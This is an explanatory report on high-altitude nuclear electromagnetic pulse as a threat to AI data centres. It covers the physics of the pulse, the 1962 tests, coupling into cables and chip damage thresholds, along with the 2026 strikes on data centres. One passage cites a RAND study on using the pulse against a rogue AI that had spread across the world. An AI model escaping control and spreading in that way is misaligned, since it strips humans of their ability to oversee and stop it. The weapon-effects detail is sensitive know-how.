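# High-altitude nuclear electromagnetic pulse as a threat to AI data centres

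## What is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, and why is it discussed in connection with AI?

A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) is the burst of electric and magnetic fields that reaches the ground after a nuclear weapon explodes more than about 30 kilometres up. Radiation from the explosion knocks electrons out of air molecules, and the Earth's magnetic field turns their motion into a very brief, powerful pulse of radio waves. This pulse and the slower disturbances that follow it can disrupt or break electronics and power grids over a wide area. American and Soviet weapons tests in the late 1950s and early 1960s first suggested this danger. According to *Ensuring Electricity Infrastructure Resilience Against Deliberate Electromagnetic Threats* (Humphreys, 2022), a report for the US Congress, the tests pointed to possible damage many hundreds of miles away.

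The pulse has three parts that follow in quick succession. E1 lasts well under a microsecond and threatens electronics. E2 is weaker and acts much like nearby lightning. E3 lasts from seconds to minutes and drives currents through long power lines, which can damage large transformers on the high-voltage grid.

A nuclear weapon that explodes near the ground kills and destroys through blast, heat and radiation. It also produces an electromagnetic pulse, but the strongest fields stay close to the explosion, where the other effects do more damage. When a weapon explodes high above the atmosphere, there is hardly any air to carry a blast wave, so no buildings fall, and the heat starts no fires on the ground. People below might see a flash, but the effect on their lights, phones and computers is disputed. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended American and Soviet tests of this kind, and nobody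 has observed the effect of a nuclear pulse on a modern power grid or an AI data centre.

For decades, high-altitude electromagnetic pulse mainly concerned soldiers, civil-defence planners and people who worry about the electricity supply. It is now also discussed in connection with AI, for two reasons. First, some writers expect rival states to sabotage one another's AI projects. One proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), would have states use the threat of sabotage to deter each other from a bid for AI dominance. Second, others have considered the pulse as a weapon against AI itself. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, examines it as a last resort against a rogue AI that had spread around the world, alongside a shutdown of the global internet and the use of specialised AI tools.

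### Field strength, decibels, upset and damage

Engineers describe the pulse by its field strength, measured in volts per metre. A nine-volt battery connected to two large metal plates a metre apart produces a field of about nine volts per metre between them. If the plates are a centimetre apart, the field is about 900 volts per metre. The natural electric field near the ground in fair weather is around 100 volts per metre, which nobody notices because it barely changes. E1 can reach many thousands of volts per metre and rises to its peak in billionths of a second. The speed matters as well as the size because a rapidly changing field produces voltage and current in any wire it crosses, as a broadcast does in a radio aerial.

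That process is called coupling. Humphreys describes two ways E1 can reach a device. The field can act directly on the components inside, or it can couple to power lines, control cables and some communications lines, which then carry the surge into the equipment connected to them. A machine attached to long cables is therefore more vulnerable than the same machine disconnected.

E3 is measured in volts per kilometre. A field of one volt per kilometre puts only a thousandth of a volt across a metre of wire, far too little to affect an appliance. Over 200 kilometres of transmission line, the same field adds up to 200 volts, and it lasts long enough to drive a nearly steady current through equipment designed for alternating current.

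Shielding is measured in decibels (dB). If the field strength is *E*₁ outside a barrier and *E*₂ inside it, the shielding is 20 log₁₀(*E*₁/*E*₂) dB. So 20 dB of shielding reduces the field strength tenfold, 40 dB a hundredfold and 60 dB a thousandfold. For example, a metal room with 40 dB of shielding reduces a field of 10,000 volts per metre outside to 100 volts per metre inside.

Two terms for failure, upset and damage, recur throughout the literature. Upset is a fault that a reset fixes, such as a frozen laptop that works again after a restart. Damage is a fault that needs repair or replacement, such as a burnt-out power supply. The difference largely determines whether a site is out of service for an afternoon or a year, although upset can lead to damage. For example, a frozen controller might stop a cooling pump, and if the automatic cut-outs also fail, the machines it cools may overheat.

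### What an AI data centre consists of

A data centre is a building full of computers that people use remotely. An AI data centre differs from others in its accelerators, which are chips that carry out vast numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Those calculations make up most of the work of training or running an AI model. The accelerators are mounted on circuit boards in long rows of tall metal cabinets called racks, and copper cables and glass fibres link them into a network. Training a large model can occupy many thousands of accelerators for weeks. They exchange results throughout, so a fault in one part of the system can halt the whole job until the operators restart it from a saved copy.

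The rest of the building supplies those racks with power and cooling. Transformers on the site step down the voltage of electricity from the grid, switchgear directs the current, and power supplies in the racks convert it into the low-voltage direct current that electronics need. The chips turn nearly all of that energy into heat, which fans or piped liquid carry away with the help of pumps, chillers and their electronic controls. If the grid fails, batteries typically supply power for some minutes while diesel generators start, and the generators run for as long as they have fuel. Losing any one of these systems can stop the computing even if every accelerator is undamaged.

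Data centres are large and getting larger. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Connor Martin, a fellow at an American think tank, puts the historical average at about 100,000 square feet, somewhat more than a football pitch. The sites used to train the most advanced AI can be far bigger. The original plan for one campus in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) covered ten square miles, though the project is reportedly under review. *UN adviser says AI data centres now major military targets* (Kitson, 2026) reports an estimate from Mehdi Paryavi, the founder of an industry think tank, that a single facility can cost $25 billion and take years to complete.

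Money on that scale buys only a modest number of sites, so a good deal of the world's compute (the specialised chips available for AI and the calculation they can do) is in a few very large data centres. Martin adds that data centres are hard to hide and, unlike bombers, cannot be moved out of danger.

### The attacks of 2026

Hackers have targeted data centres for decades. Physical attacks on them were new in 2026, according to *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report reprinted by Egypt Independent.

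Technology Magazine's *Iran-US-Israel War* dates the first attack on data centres in the Gulf to Sunday 1 March. Iranian drones hit two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, and a drone that landed near a third site, in Bahrain, damaged it, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026). Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from fighting the fires. Iran struck the Bahrain site again on 21 July. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) relays Iran's claim that cruise missiles destroyed it. Attackers tend to exaggerate, but satellite images showed extensive damage. By early August, Iran and the United States had between them attacked at least five data centres in the region, including one Iranian site, as Egypt Independent reported.

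According to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), Amazon concluded in September that it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline. By then, most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or copies they could still reach.

That same month the practice spread to the war in Ukraine. According to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group cited in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine's digital infrastructure* (2026), Russia stepped up strikes on data centres and telecoms from mid-September. On 25 September Russian forces hit a Kyiv office building that housed a data centre of the telecoms company Datagroup, which kept its services running from backup sites. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data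 centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026) reports that a strike the next day forced another data centre in the city to shut down, taking several television channels off the air. TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) put the number of households with disrupted internet at 100,000. On 29 September, Xinhua's *Russia strikes 2 Kiev data centers, missile depot in overnight attack* (2026) reported that Russia's Defence Ministry had announced overnight strikes on two more Kyiv data centres.

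Ukraine responded with similar attacks, and its targets included machines that train AI. Between 8 and 11 October its drones hit three data centres of Yandex, often described as Russia's Google, at Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that work stopped at Sasovo and Vladimir and that Kaluga lost several modules. After the first strike alone, connectivity on Yandex's network fell to around 70 per cent of normal, according to monitoring data in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026). The drones' maker, Fire Point, described Kaluga as Yandex's largest data centre, with a design capacity of 63 megawatts, in a statement carried by Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). That is about the average consumption of 50,000 American homes.

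Strikes then hit a data centre of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, on 14 October and one serving the social network VKontakte on 18 October. The next night, a Russian ballistic missile destroyed the equipment in a Datagroup data centre so thoroughly that the company ruled out restoring it, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026).

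It is uncertain how much this set back Russian AI, as the affected companies have disclosed little. Most experts expect repairs to take months, if not years, according to Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026), but these are outsiders' forecasts. Martin expects a further setback for Russian AI but hardly any effect on the global race, because Russia was already years behind.

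All of these attacks used drones or missiles with conventional explosives, not an electromagnetic pulse. They show that states will attack data centres and openly defend doing so. Iran said that Amazon's cloud served American military intelligence, and Russia said that Ukrainian data centres processed intelligence for the army. But nothing about the attacks suggests that anyone would use a nuclear weapon against a data centre, and a state that can already reach one with drones has little need to.

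Amazon's customers and Datagroup (the first time) recovered because they had spare capacity somewhere the attack had not reached. Fortune reports that Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centres, but the drones hit three key facilities in four days, stopping work at two and disabling part of the third. A pulse that covers hundreds of miles could reach a data centre and its backup in the same instant.

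### The chain of conditions

For a pulse to hold back AI, four things have to happen in turn.

1. The warhead arrives. A missile has to carry it to the right part of the sky, and it has to detonate before any defence destroys it.
2. The field is strong enough at the site. E1 can extend across a continent, but Humphreys notes that its peak covers a much smaller area, and walls and shielding weaken it further.
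3. Equipment or power fails. Either will do. Accelerators that survive untouched are of no use if the grid is down and the generators have run dry.
4. Replacement is slow. If the operators can reset their machines, or buy new ones within weeks, the attack causes an expensive interruption and little more.

The four conditions are less likely to hold together than any one of them is alone. If, purely for illustration, each had a 70 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones had, the chance of all four holding would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. The real figures are unknown and depend heavily on who attacks. A state with a large, well-tested missile force is more likely to meet the first condition, and probably the second. A long regional blackout would itself slow the delivery of spare parts.

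In *Electromagnetic Pulse*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) classes an extreme pulse as a low-probability, high-consequence event. It thinks an adversary with basic nuclear weapons and missiles might disrupt a region but would be unlikely to cause catastrophic damage to the American grid on a continental scale. A highly developed nuclear power might cause widespread harm with a complex attack during an escalating war. Humphreys finds broad agreement that the pulse may endanger the grid, but disagreement about nearly everything else, including the level of risk and whether large-scale protection is worthwhile or even feasible.

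The wars of 2026 offer some evidence on the fourth condition, although explosives rather than a pulse did the damage. Amazon has promised to replace what it lost in the Gulf, and it planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. Yandex's three supercomputers were all in the data centres that Ukraine struck. They ran on A100 accelerators from the American firm Nvidia, and Martin doubts that Russia can easily get more.

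## How does a nuclear explosion in space produce a pulse on the ground?

The field that reaches the ground forms in a layer of the atmosphere roughly 20 to 40 kilometres up, where radiation from the explosion first meets enough air to stop it.

Physicists took nearly twenty years to explain the pulse. At the first nuclear test, in 1945, the team shielded its electronics, reportedly because the physicist Enrico Fermi expected interference, according to *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP)* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010). Equipment kept failing at tests in the early 1950s, and people were slow to suspect the pulse, according to *The Electromagnetic Pulse and Its Effects*, a chapter of the official American textbook on nuclear weapons. In 1957 the physicist Hans Bethe estimated the signal from a high-altitude explosion, but his figure was far too low. When the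 United States exploded weapons high above the Pacific in 1962, the pulse drove some of the measuring instruments off the scale. Conrad Longmire at Los Alamos, and William Karzas and Richard Latter at RAND, then independently found the explanation that physicists still use.

### How E1 forms

A nuclear explosion gives off a very brief burst of gamma rays, which are photons with far more energy than those of visible light. They carry less than 1 per cent of the explosion's energy. They travel outwards in a thin shell at the speed of light. Nothing in space stops them, but the part of the shell that faces the Earth runs into increasingly dense air.

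In the atmosphere, a gamma ray strikes an electron in an air molecule and knocks it loose, a process called Compton scattering. *Anthropogenic Space Weather* (Gombosi, Baker and colleagues, 2016) goes through Longmire's worked example, in which each gamma ray has an energy of about 2 million electronvolts, around a million times that of a photon of visible light. The gamma ray passes about half of its energy to the electron, which shoots off at 94 per cent of the speed of light, mostly in the direction the gamma ray was travelling.

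Many electrons moving in the same direction form an electric current. A current that runs straight outwards from the explosion produces only a local field, which does not reach the ground. Bethe's estimate was wrong because it left out the next step.

The Earth's magnetic field pushes a moving electron sideways and bends its path into part of a circle. The radius is *r* = *p*/(*eB*), where *p* is the electron's momentum, *e* its charge and *B* the strength of the magnetic field. Longmire's figures give a radius of about 85 metres. A full circle would be about 530 metres long, but collisions with air stop the electron after some 170 metres, so it completes only a third of a turn. This is enough to produce a pulse because all the electrons in the neighbourhood turn the same way at nearly the same moment, creating a sudden sideways current that radiates much as the current in a radio mast does.

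The pulse is strong because radio waves produced at different heights in the layer add up. Gamma rays and radio waves both travel at the speed of light, so the waves from the top of the layer reach each lower level just as the gamma rays are knocking electrons loose there. The waves produced at each level reinforce those from above, over tens of kilometres. Savage and colleagues compare this to a phased-array antenna, in which many small transmitters time their waves to arrive together.

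The pulse is short because the electrons nearly keep up with their own radiation. An electron at 94 per cent of the speed of light falls behind the wave it emits by only 6 per cent of the distance the wave covers. The radiation it emits over its first 50 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) therefore arrives at an observer on the ground over a period of about 3 nanoseconds.

Hardly any gamma rays remain below the layer to strengthen the wave. The wave travels on to the ground as an ordinary radio signal, weakening only as it spreads out. None of the weapon's gamma rays, X-rays or neutrons reach the ground.

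### Why the peak levels off

The fast electrons also limit the pulse they create. Each one collides with air molecules and frees about 30,000 slower electrons before it stops. These slower electrons make the air conduct electricity. The electric field of the growing pulse drives them in a current that opposes the one producing the pulse.

If the conductivity of the air is *σ* and the field is *E*, the opposing current per unit area is *σE*. The field stops growing when *σE* roughly matches *J*, the current per unit area from the turning electrons, so its limit is *E* ≈ *J*/*σ*. More gamma rays raise both *J* and *σ*, so the ratio changes much less than either. Because of this effect, which they call saturation, engineers can sensibly use a single worst-case figure of 50,000 volts per metre for the peak of E1.

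### The standard waveform

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for electrical equipment, published a formula for a worst-case E1 in 1996:

*E*(*t*) = 65,000 × (exp(−4×10⁷*t*) − exp(−6×10⁸*t*)) V/m

Here *t* is the time in seconds since the pulse arrived. Both exponentials equal 1 at the start, so the field starts at zero. The second decays fifteen times as fast as the first, so the field rises quickly, then falls more slowly as the first decays.

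The field peaks when its slope is zero, at *t* = ln(15)/(5.6×10⁸), or about 4.84 nanoseconds. Putting that into the formula gives 65,000 × (0.824 − 0.055), which is 50,000 volts per metre. The rise from 10 to 90 per cent of the peak takes about 2.5 nanoseconds, in which light travels about 75 centimetres. The field stays above half its peak for 23 nanoseconds. It falls to about 8,800 volts per metre after 50 nanoseconds and to 1,200 after 100.

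The E1 pulse has a strong peak field but carries little energy, about 0.115 joules per square metre. Savage and colleagues compare it with a 10-kilowatt FM radio station a mile away. The station's peak field is about 73,500 times weaker, yet it delivers as much energy in just over three minutes. E1 delivers its energy far faster, with power peaking at 6.6 megawatts per square metre.

No real explosion would produce exactly this curve. Pulses tend to be sharper near the middle of the exposed area and lower and slower towards the edge, but a standard has to use one shape for all of them. The chosen shape has changed over time. A Bell Laboratories waveform from 1975, described in *Radiative Reactions and Coherence Modeling in the High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse*, had the same peak but took about 10 nanoseconds to rise and more than 100 to fall to half its peak.

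### E2 and E3

Some gamma rays bounce off air molecules before they knock electrons loose, and neutrons from the explosion produce more gamma rays when they hit the air. The result is E2, which forms in much the same way as E1 but, according to Gombosi and colleagues, lasts several thousand times as long and is several hundred times weaker. *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (Horton, 2019), from the American electricity industry's research institute, puts E2 at 100 volts per metre. Most of it is over within a hundredth of a second. The lightning protection already on power systems should also cope with E2, unless E1 has just disabled it.

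E3 has a different origin. The explosion disturbs the Earth's magnetic field in two phases, and the changing field produces an electric field in the ground.

The blast phase lasts from about 1 to 10 seconds. The remains of the weapon are so hot that they form a plasma, an electrically charged gas that conducts well. As the plasma expands, it pushes the magnetic field lines aside and opens a bubble in the field. X-rays from the explosion have already turned a layer of air 80 to 110 kilometres up into a conductor. *EMP/GMD Phase 0 Report* (Rivera, Backhaus and colleagues, 2016), a review by two American weapons laboratories, states that this layer holds the field lines in place and shields the ground beneath it from large disturbances. The blast phase therefore produces fairly weak fields, though over a very wide area.

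The heave phase follows and lasts until about 300 seconds after the explosion. Debris and hot air stream down along the magnetic field lines and heat a patch of the upper atmosphere. The heated patch rises, and because it conducts electricity, its movement across the magnetic field drives a current through it. The currents overhead induce opposite currents in the ground, and because the ground resists them, an electric field appears along its surface. This electric field is strongest beneath the hottest part of the patch, and the heave phase covers a much smaller area than the blast phase.

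Horton's study of the American grid used an E3 field of 35 volts per kilometre, which Los Alamos National Laboratory had calculated. This field is more than a million times weaker than the standard E1 peak, but the voltage it induces adds up over long power lines.

E3 is also harder to calculate, because it depends on the rock deep underground as well as on events in space. MRC, a contractor that modelled E3 for the US Defense Nuclear Agency, had only limited success with simple models because the currents overhead formed such complicated patterns. It concluded that several distinct mechanisms produced the signals recorded in 1962.

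### How far the pulse reaches

E1 travels in straight lines, so it reaches only those places where the explosion is above the horizon. Imagine a triangle with corners at the centre of the Earth, the explosion and the farthest point on the ground that the explosion can "see". The line of sight just grazes the surface there, so the angle at that corner is a right angle. With *R* for the radius of the Earth and *h* for the height of the explosion, the angle at the centre of the Earth is arccos(*R*/(*R* + *h*)), and the distance along the ground is

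*d* = *R* · arccos(*R*/(*R* + *h*))

Starfish Prime, the best-known American test, exploded at an altitude of 400 kilometres. With *R* = 6,371 kilometres, the formula gives *d* ≈ 2,200 kilometres. Honolulu, about 1,445 kilometres away, was well within that distance. The pulse would have taken 1.3 milliseconds to reach the point directly below and 7.6 milliseconds to reach the horizon. The difference is less than half a cycle of American mains current, so for most purposes the pulse hits the whole area at once.

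The strongest fields cover only a small part of this area, so maps that show it as a uniform circle are misleading. The gamma rays thin out as they spread, and towards the edge they pass through the air at a shallow angle, which weakens and lengthens the pulse. Electrons that move along a magnetic field line do not turn, so E1 almost vanishes at one spot. In an example calculated by Savage and colleagues, the peak field averaged over the whole exposed area was only about 10 per cent of the maximum, which would be about 5,000 volts per metre for a maximum of 50,000.

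### Is 50,000 volts per metre too high?

Mario Rabinowitz, a physicist at Horton's institute, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), thought the standard figure was much too high. His main argument, in *Effect of the Fast Nuclear Electromagnetic Pulse on the Electric Power Grid*, concerns energy. He took an older and longer design pulse, spread it at full strength over the whole area that Starfish Prime exposed, and added up the energy. The total was six times the energy of all the gamma rays that headed towards the Earth, which is impossible.

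This is a good argument against the claim of 50,000 volts per metre from coast to coast, which Rabinowitz had heard at technical meetings as well as from the press. It is much weaker against a peak of that size in one place. Savage and colleagues made a similar check using the shorter IEC pulse and allowing for the weaker field away from the peak. In their example, E1 needed only about 0.6 per cent of the energy of the gamma rays heading towards the Earth.

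Rabinowitz also calculated that, to produce the design pulse, each electron would have to radiate hundreds of trillions of times what one electron gives off alone, and took this to imply an improbable, laser-like coordination. But in the accepted theory, the electrons are coordinated because the passing shell of gamma rays sets them moving in step and the same magnetic field turns them all the same way. When *N* electrons radiate in step, their combined power is *N*² times that of one electron, so an enormous increase per electron is to be expected.

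The few available measurements, which vary in quality, support the accepted theory. According to Gombosi and colleagues, Starfish Prime and two other American tests in 1962 showed early pulses of tens of thousands of volts per metre. Savage and colleagues reproduce a recording from one high-altitude test that closely matches the calculated pulse. Analysts could make that comparison only years later, after correcting for distortion from the instruments and the metal aircraft that carried them.

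Nobody has settled the exact peak field strength. *Radiative Reactions and Coherence Modeling in the High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse* suggests that the pulse may slow the electrons that produce it, and that the usual calculations may be too high because they neglect this. But Savage and colleagues report that newer methods of modelling the freed electrons generally give less conductive air and a stronger field. Horton reports that Los Alamos supplied EPRI with a nominal peak of 25,000 volts per metre, half the IEC's figure. Researchers are still refining the 1960s theory, and *The Karzas-Latter-Seiler Model of a High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse* (2024) presents a new computer code for it. For a randomly chosen data centre, this factor-of-two uncertainty in the peak matters less than location, because most of the exposed area receives a small fraction of the peak.

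### Starfish Prime and the streetlights of Honolulu

At about 11 p.m. Hawaiian time on 8 July 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon above the Pacific near Johnston Atoll. The sky over Hawaii lit up for about seven minutes. Several people called the police to report that the lights on two streets had gone out at the instant of the explosion, and a Honolulu newspaper carried the story the next day.

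These streetlights became the most quoted example of damage from the pulse, but for years hardly anyone checked the story. Vittitoe then pieced it together in *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?* (1989), using old repair notes, a surviving circuit drawing and conversations with the foreman who had supervised the repairs.

About 30 strings of lights failed, roughly 1 per cent of those on the island of Oahu. Each string was a loop of around 20 lamps fed by a small transformer. A kind of fuse, made of two small lead discs with a thin plastic washer between them, was connected across the transformer's output. If the loop broke, the voltage would climb until a spark jumped between the discs and melted some of the lead, which let the current bypass the break. On the night of the test, a surge apparently caused this spark in unbroken loops, so the current bypassed the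 lamps and they went out.

No bulbs failed, and a repairman could file the lead smooth, put the discs back and have the lights on again in about five minutes. But 30 strings had gone out at once, while a severe storm typically knocked out about four. The surviving records list only 23 repairs, though the foreman told Vittitoe that there were many more and that the workmen had not done all the paperwork.

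Vittitoe then calculated whether the pulse could have tripped the loops. Longmire had estimated the peak field at Honolulu at 5,600 volts per metre, which Vittitoe thought accurate to within a factor of two. An idealised line in that field would develop about 20,000 volts. After allowing for how the surge divided and reflected at junctions in the wiring, Vittitoe calculated about 950 volts at the discs, which were designed to spark at 1,000 to 1,200. The circuit's own supply could add several hundred volts if the surge arrived at the right moment in the cycle. A surge so close to the threshold would trip some loops but not others, which is what happened.

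A calculation with that many steps can be adjusted in many places. Sandia National Laboratories' *Did high-altitude EMP (electromagnetic pulse) cause the Hawaiian streetlight incident*, an earlier version of the same work, reported voltages above the threshold rather than at it. The timing and number of failures are better evidence than the exact voltage.

The one serious rival explanation was that the glow in the sky might have triggered the lamps' light-sensitive switches, turning so many lamps off and on together that the circuits failed. Vittitoe rejected this because the switches had built-in delays of several seconds to several minutes, so that headlights and lightning would not trigger them. An engineer watching from a hillside that night also saw no streetlights go out.

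The fuses on the individual lamps show that simple predictions can be unreliable. Vittitoe calculated that the pulse could have driven about 140 amperes through lines built for 6.6, enough to blow many of those fuses, yet none failed. Colleagues at Sandia later tested twelve of them with 1,000-volt pulses lasting less than a millionth of a second. All twelve survived, although the voltage was five times their maximum rating.

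Evidence for the other effects in Hawaii is weaker. Savage and colleagues list burglar alarms and air-raid sirens that went off, a microwave communications link that stopped working and a damaged research transmitter. Rabinowitz notes that the power company reported no broken lines or tripped circuit breakers, and that telephone, radio and television stayed in full operation, which is hard to reconcile with the failure of the microwave link. A Senate hearing in 1963 discussed the burglar alarms, and Rabinowitz thinks the record suggests a cause other than the pulse.

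### The Soviet tests over Kazakhstan

The Soviet Union carried out its high-altitude tests over land, exposing long lines of the kind that modern countries depend on. Savage and colleagues describe the test area as a vast desert with antiquated equipment, whereas Emanuelson's *Soviet Test 184* describes it as large and populated, poor by today's standards but heavily industrialised and electrified.

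The most detailed claims concern the test of 22 October 1962. According to *Soviet Project K nuclear tests*, an encyclopaedia article, Soviet engineers were monitoring a 570-kilometre telephone line. Repeaters, which boost the signal, divided the line into sections of 40 to 80 kilometres, each protected against overvoltage by fuses and gas-filled devices. The pulse drove currents of 1,500 to 3,400 amperes, blew every fuse and set off every overvoltage device. The article also says the test shut down 1,000 kilometres of shallow-buried power cable between the cities now called Astana and Almaty and destroyed the power plant at Karaganda.

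Most of what Western specialists know about the damage goes back to a talk that Vladimir Loborev, a Russian professor, gave in 1994, more than thirty years after the tests. The list in Savage and colleagues comes from one of the slides, with notes that Radasky added from what Loborev said. It includes:

- an overhead communication line
- a buried communication line more than 600 kilometres from the point below the explosion
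- power-line insulators, whose failure short-circuited a line and brought some wires down
- diesel generators
- antenna systems.

Savage and colleagues think the slower parts of the pulse contributed to the failures of the two communication lines, and attribute the rest to E1.

Some of these reports are more reliable than others. The failure of communication lines is the best supported, since it appears in both accounts and fits what theory predicts for long conductors. The damage to insulators and generators rests on Loborev's talk, which does not include how many generators failed or kept running. The shutdown of the power cable is plausible, but Savage and colleagues do not list it. They also do not list the destruction of the Karaganda plant, which is the most dramatic claim and the one to treat with most caution. Some Soviet measurements of E3 did reach the West, and Savage and colleagues'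 company, Metatech, has used them to check its models.

### From 1962 to today's equipment

Neither the light damage in Hawaii nor the heavier damage in Kazakhstan is a good guide to how a pulse would affect a modern data centre. In 1962, electronics relied largely on glass valves, and electromechanical relays protected the power grid. Both were bulky and could withstand a good deal of electrical stress. Modern chips have microscopic features and run on a few volts, and a pulse lasting tens of nanoseconds spans many processor clock cycles. Far more of the world also now depends on electronic controls. Hawaii was a long way from the explosion, and an island has no transmission lines hundreds of kilometres long.

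Some changes since 1962 have helped. Glass fibre has replaced many copper communication lines, and fibre without metal in it carries no surge. Surge arresters have also improved. Savage and colleagues still think that E1 would probably be a bigger problem now than in 1962, and this seems right, although the old tests cannot show how much bigger.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibits new high-altitude nuclear tests. It allowed underground tests because the negotiators wanted to avoid the issue of on-site inspections, according to Bowdoin College's *beneath the surface nuclear testing moves underground* (2023). Underground tests helped researchers study some effects of radiation on small systems, but they could not recreate the whole process that produces the pulse, which needs many kilometres of thin air.

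Simulators took over from nuclear tests. They produce the electromagnetic field directly, without gamma rays or the upper atmosphere. An electrical generator releases a sudden pulse, and large antennas or metal structures direct it at the equipment under test. The US Air Force ran its first such experiments in 1963 and 1964, and by 1967 it had a simulator big enough for missiles. Laboratories also inject surges directly into cables to imitate what a long line would pick up.

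Simulators let engineers repeat a test, raise the field in steps and see what fails. But a simulated pulse does not always affect a ground installation in the same way as the pulse from a high-altitude explosion, so SRI, an American research institute, compared a transportable military simulator with the pulse expected from such an explosion. A simulator can expose a computer, a vehicle or perhaps a small building, but not a power grid and everything connected to it. Many of the largest simulators are no longer in use.

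## When does the pulse disrupt or destroy electronics, including AI chips?

How much E1 harms a chip depends mainly on how strongly the pulse couples to the wires, cables and circuit-board tracks connected to the chip.

### How a wire picks up the pulse

An electric field pushes on the free electrons in a metal. In a straight wire the electrons can only move lengthwise, so only the part of the field that points along the wire has any effect. For a short wire, the voltage between the ends is roughly

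*V* = *E* × *L* × cos *θ*

where *E* is the field strength, *L* the length of the wire and *θ* the angle between the wire and the field. A wire in line with the field picks up the full voltage, a wire at 60 degrees to it picks up half, and a wire at right angles picks up none.

A field of 50,000 volts per metre, the standard peak for E1, produces 500 volts (50,000 × 0.01) along a 1-centimetre conductor in line with it. A metal box with 20 dB of shielding cuts the field inside to 5,000 volts per metre and the voltage to 50 volts. With 40 dB of shielding, the voltage would be 5 volts.

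These figures are upper limits, because they apply to a wire with nothing connected to it. A circuit at the end of the wire draws current, which lowers the voltage, often by a lot. On a circuit board, a track usually runs just above a sheet of copper that carries the return current. The pulse's magnetic field induces a voltage in the narrow loop formed by the track and the copper. This voltage equals the loop's area times the rate at which the field changes. If the track is 1 centimetre long and 1 millimetre above the copper, the standard pulse induces an average of about half a volt as it rises. That is about a thousandth of 500 volts, but it could still matter to a chip that runs on less than a volt.

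Even a little extra metal can make a chip more vulnerable to interference. In *Immunity of an analogue to digital converter*, Aurand, Dawson and colleagues (2008) exposed a chip to radio interference rather than a pulse. The chip alone was highly immune because its metal leads formed only a small loop, but adding a track 15 millimetres long greatly reduced that immunity.

### Why long cables are the main way in

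Cables outside a machine are far longer than the wiring inside it and have no case around them. Savage and colleagues calculated the voltages that E1 would produce in lines placed and oriented at random across the exposed area. The ranges below show the median voltages across several scenarios.

| Conductor | Typical voltage at the end |
|---|---|
| 10-metre cable on the ground | 130–350 V |
| 100-metre cable on the ground | 380–780 V |
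| 4-metre vertical cable | 1,200–4,000 V |
| 100-metre overhead power line | 2,000–6,000 V |
| 1,000-metre overhead power line | 3,000–7,000 V |

A cable ten times as long picks up less than ten times the voltage, because a surge loses energy to the wire and the ground as it travels. Anything picked up more than about a kilometre away adds very little. The short vertical cable picks up more voltage for its length than the long horizontal ones because the ground largely cancels horizontal fields near its surface but can strengthen vertical ones. Burying a cable a metre or two deep protects it considerably.

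The surge in a long cable depends on the cable's angle to the incoming pulse. If the pulse arrives from the side, it strikes the whole cable at once and produces a long, fairly weak surge. If the cable points almost towards the explosion, the surge builds up as the pulse travels along it. But a cable that points exactly at the explosion picks up almost nothing, because the pulse's electric field is at right angles to its direction of travel, and so to the cable.

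Some cables would pick up much more than the typical voltage. Savage and colleagues estimate around 10,000 volts for the top 1 per cent of ground-level cables, and vertical ones could reach 70,000. Earlier tests on telephone exchanges indicated that E1 could also induce between 1,000 and 10,000 volts on cables inside the building, depending heavily on the walls.

The best-known figures for computer networks come from the *Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the United States* (2008) by the EMP Commission, a panel set up by the US Congress. The panel modelled a router connected to four personal computers by Ethernet cables of 25, 50, 100 and 200 feet. The longest cable picked up about seven times as much current as the shortest, and the panel expected surges of roughly 100 to 700 amperes on typical cables. Faults in its tests appeared at the lower end of that range. The current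 is proportional to the field, so a building with 20 dB of shielding, which cuts the field to a tenth, would reduce a surge of 100 amperes to 10.

### What decides between upset and damage

Digital circuits represent ones and zeros by voltages, so a stray voltage can turn one into the other. An induced voltage about equal to the circuit's operating voltage may be enough to cause a temporary upset, according to the trade article *Standards, Methods and Issues of Destructive High-Power Microwave Testing*. Radasky and Savage (2010), in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference (IEMI) and Its Impact on the U.S. Power Grid*, put upset at a few volts in a critical circuit and permanent damage at some tens of volts. These figures are for the circuit itself, and the voltage where the cable enters the machine can be far higher.

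Damage usually comes from heat, and chips overheat easily because the parts that carry the surge are so small. In a time *t*, heat spreads through silicon over a distance of about √(4*Dt*), where *D* is 0.8 square centimetres per second. In 10 nanoseconds that is 1.8 micrometres, so the heat stays in a speck with a mass of about a ten-billionth of a gram. Savage and colleagues calculated that this speck would heat up by 690 million degrees if it absorbed all the energy that E1 delivers to a square metre in its first 10 nanoseconds. No circuit collects energy that efficiently, but the same figures imply that about a tenth of a microjoule, around a millionth of the E1 energy reaching a square metre, would bring the speck to its melting point.

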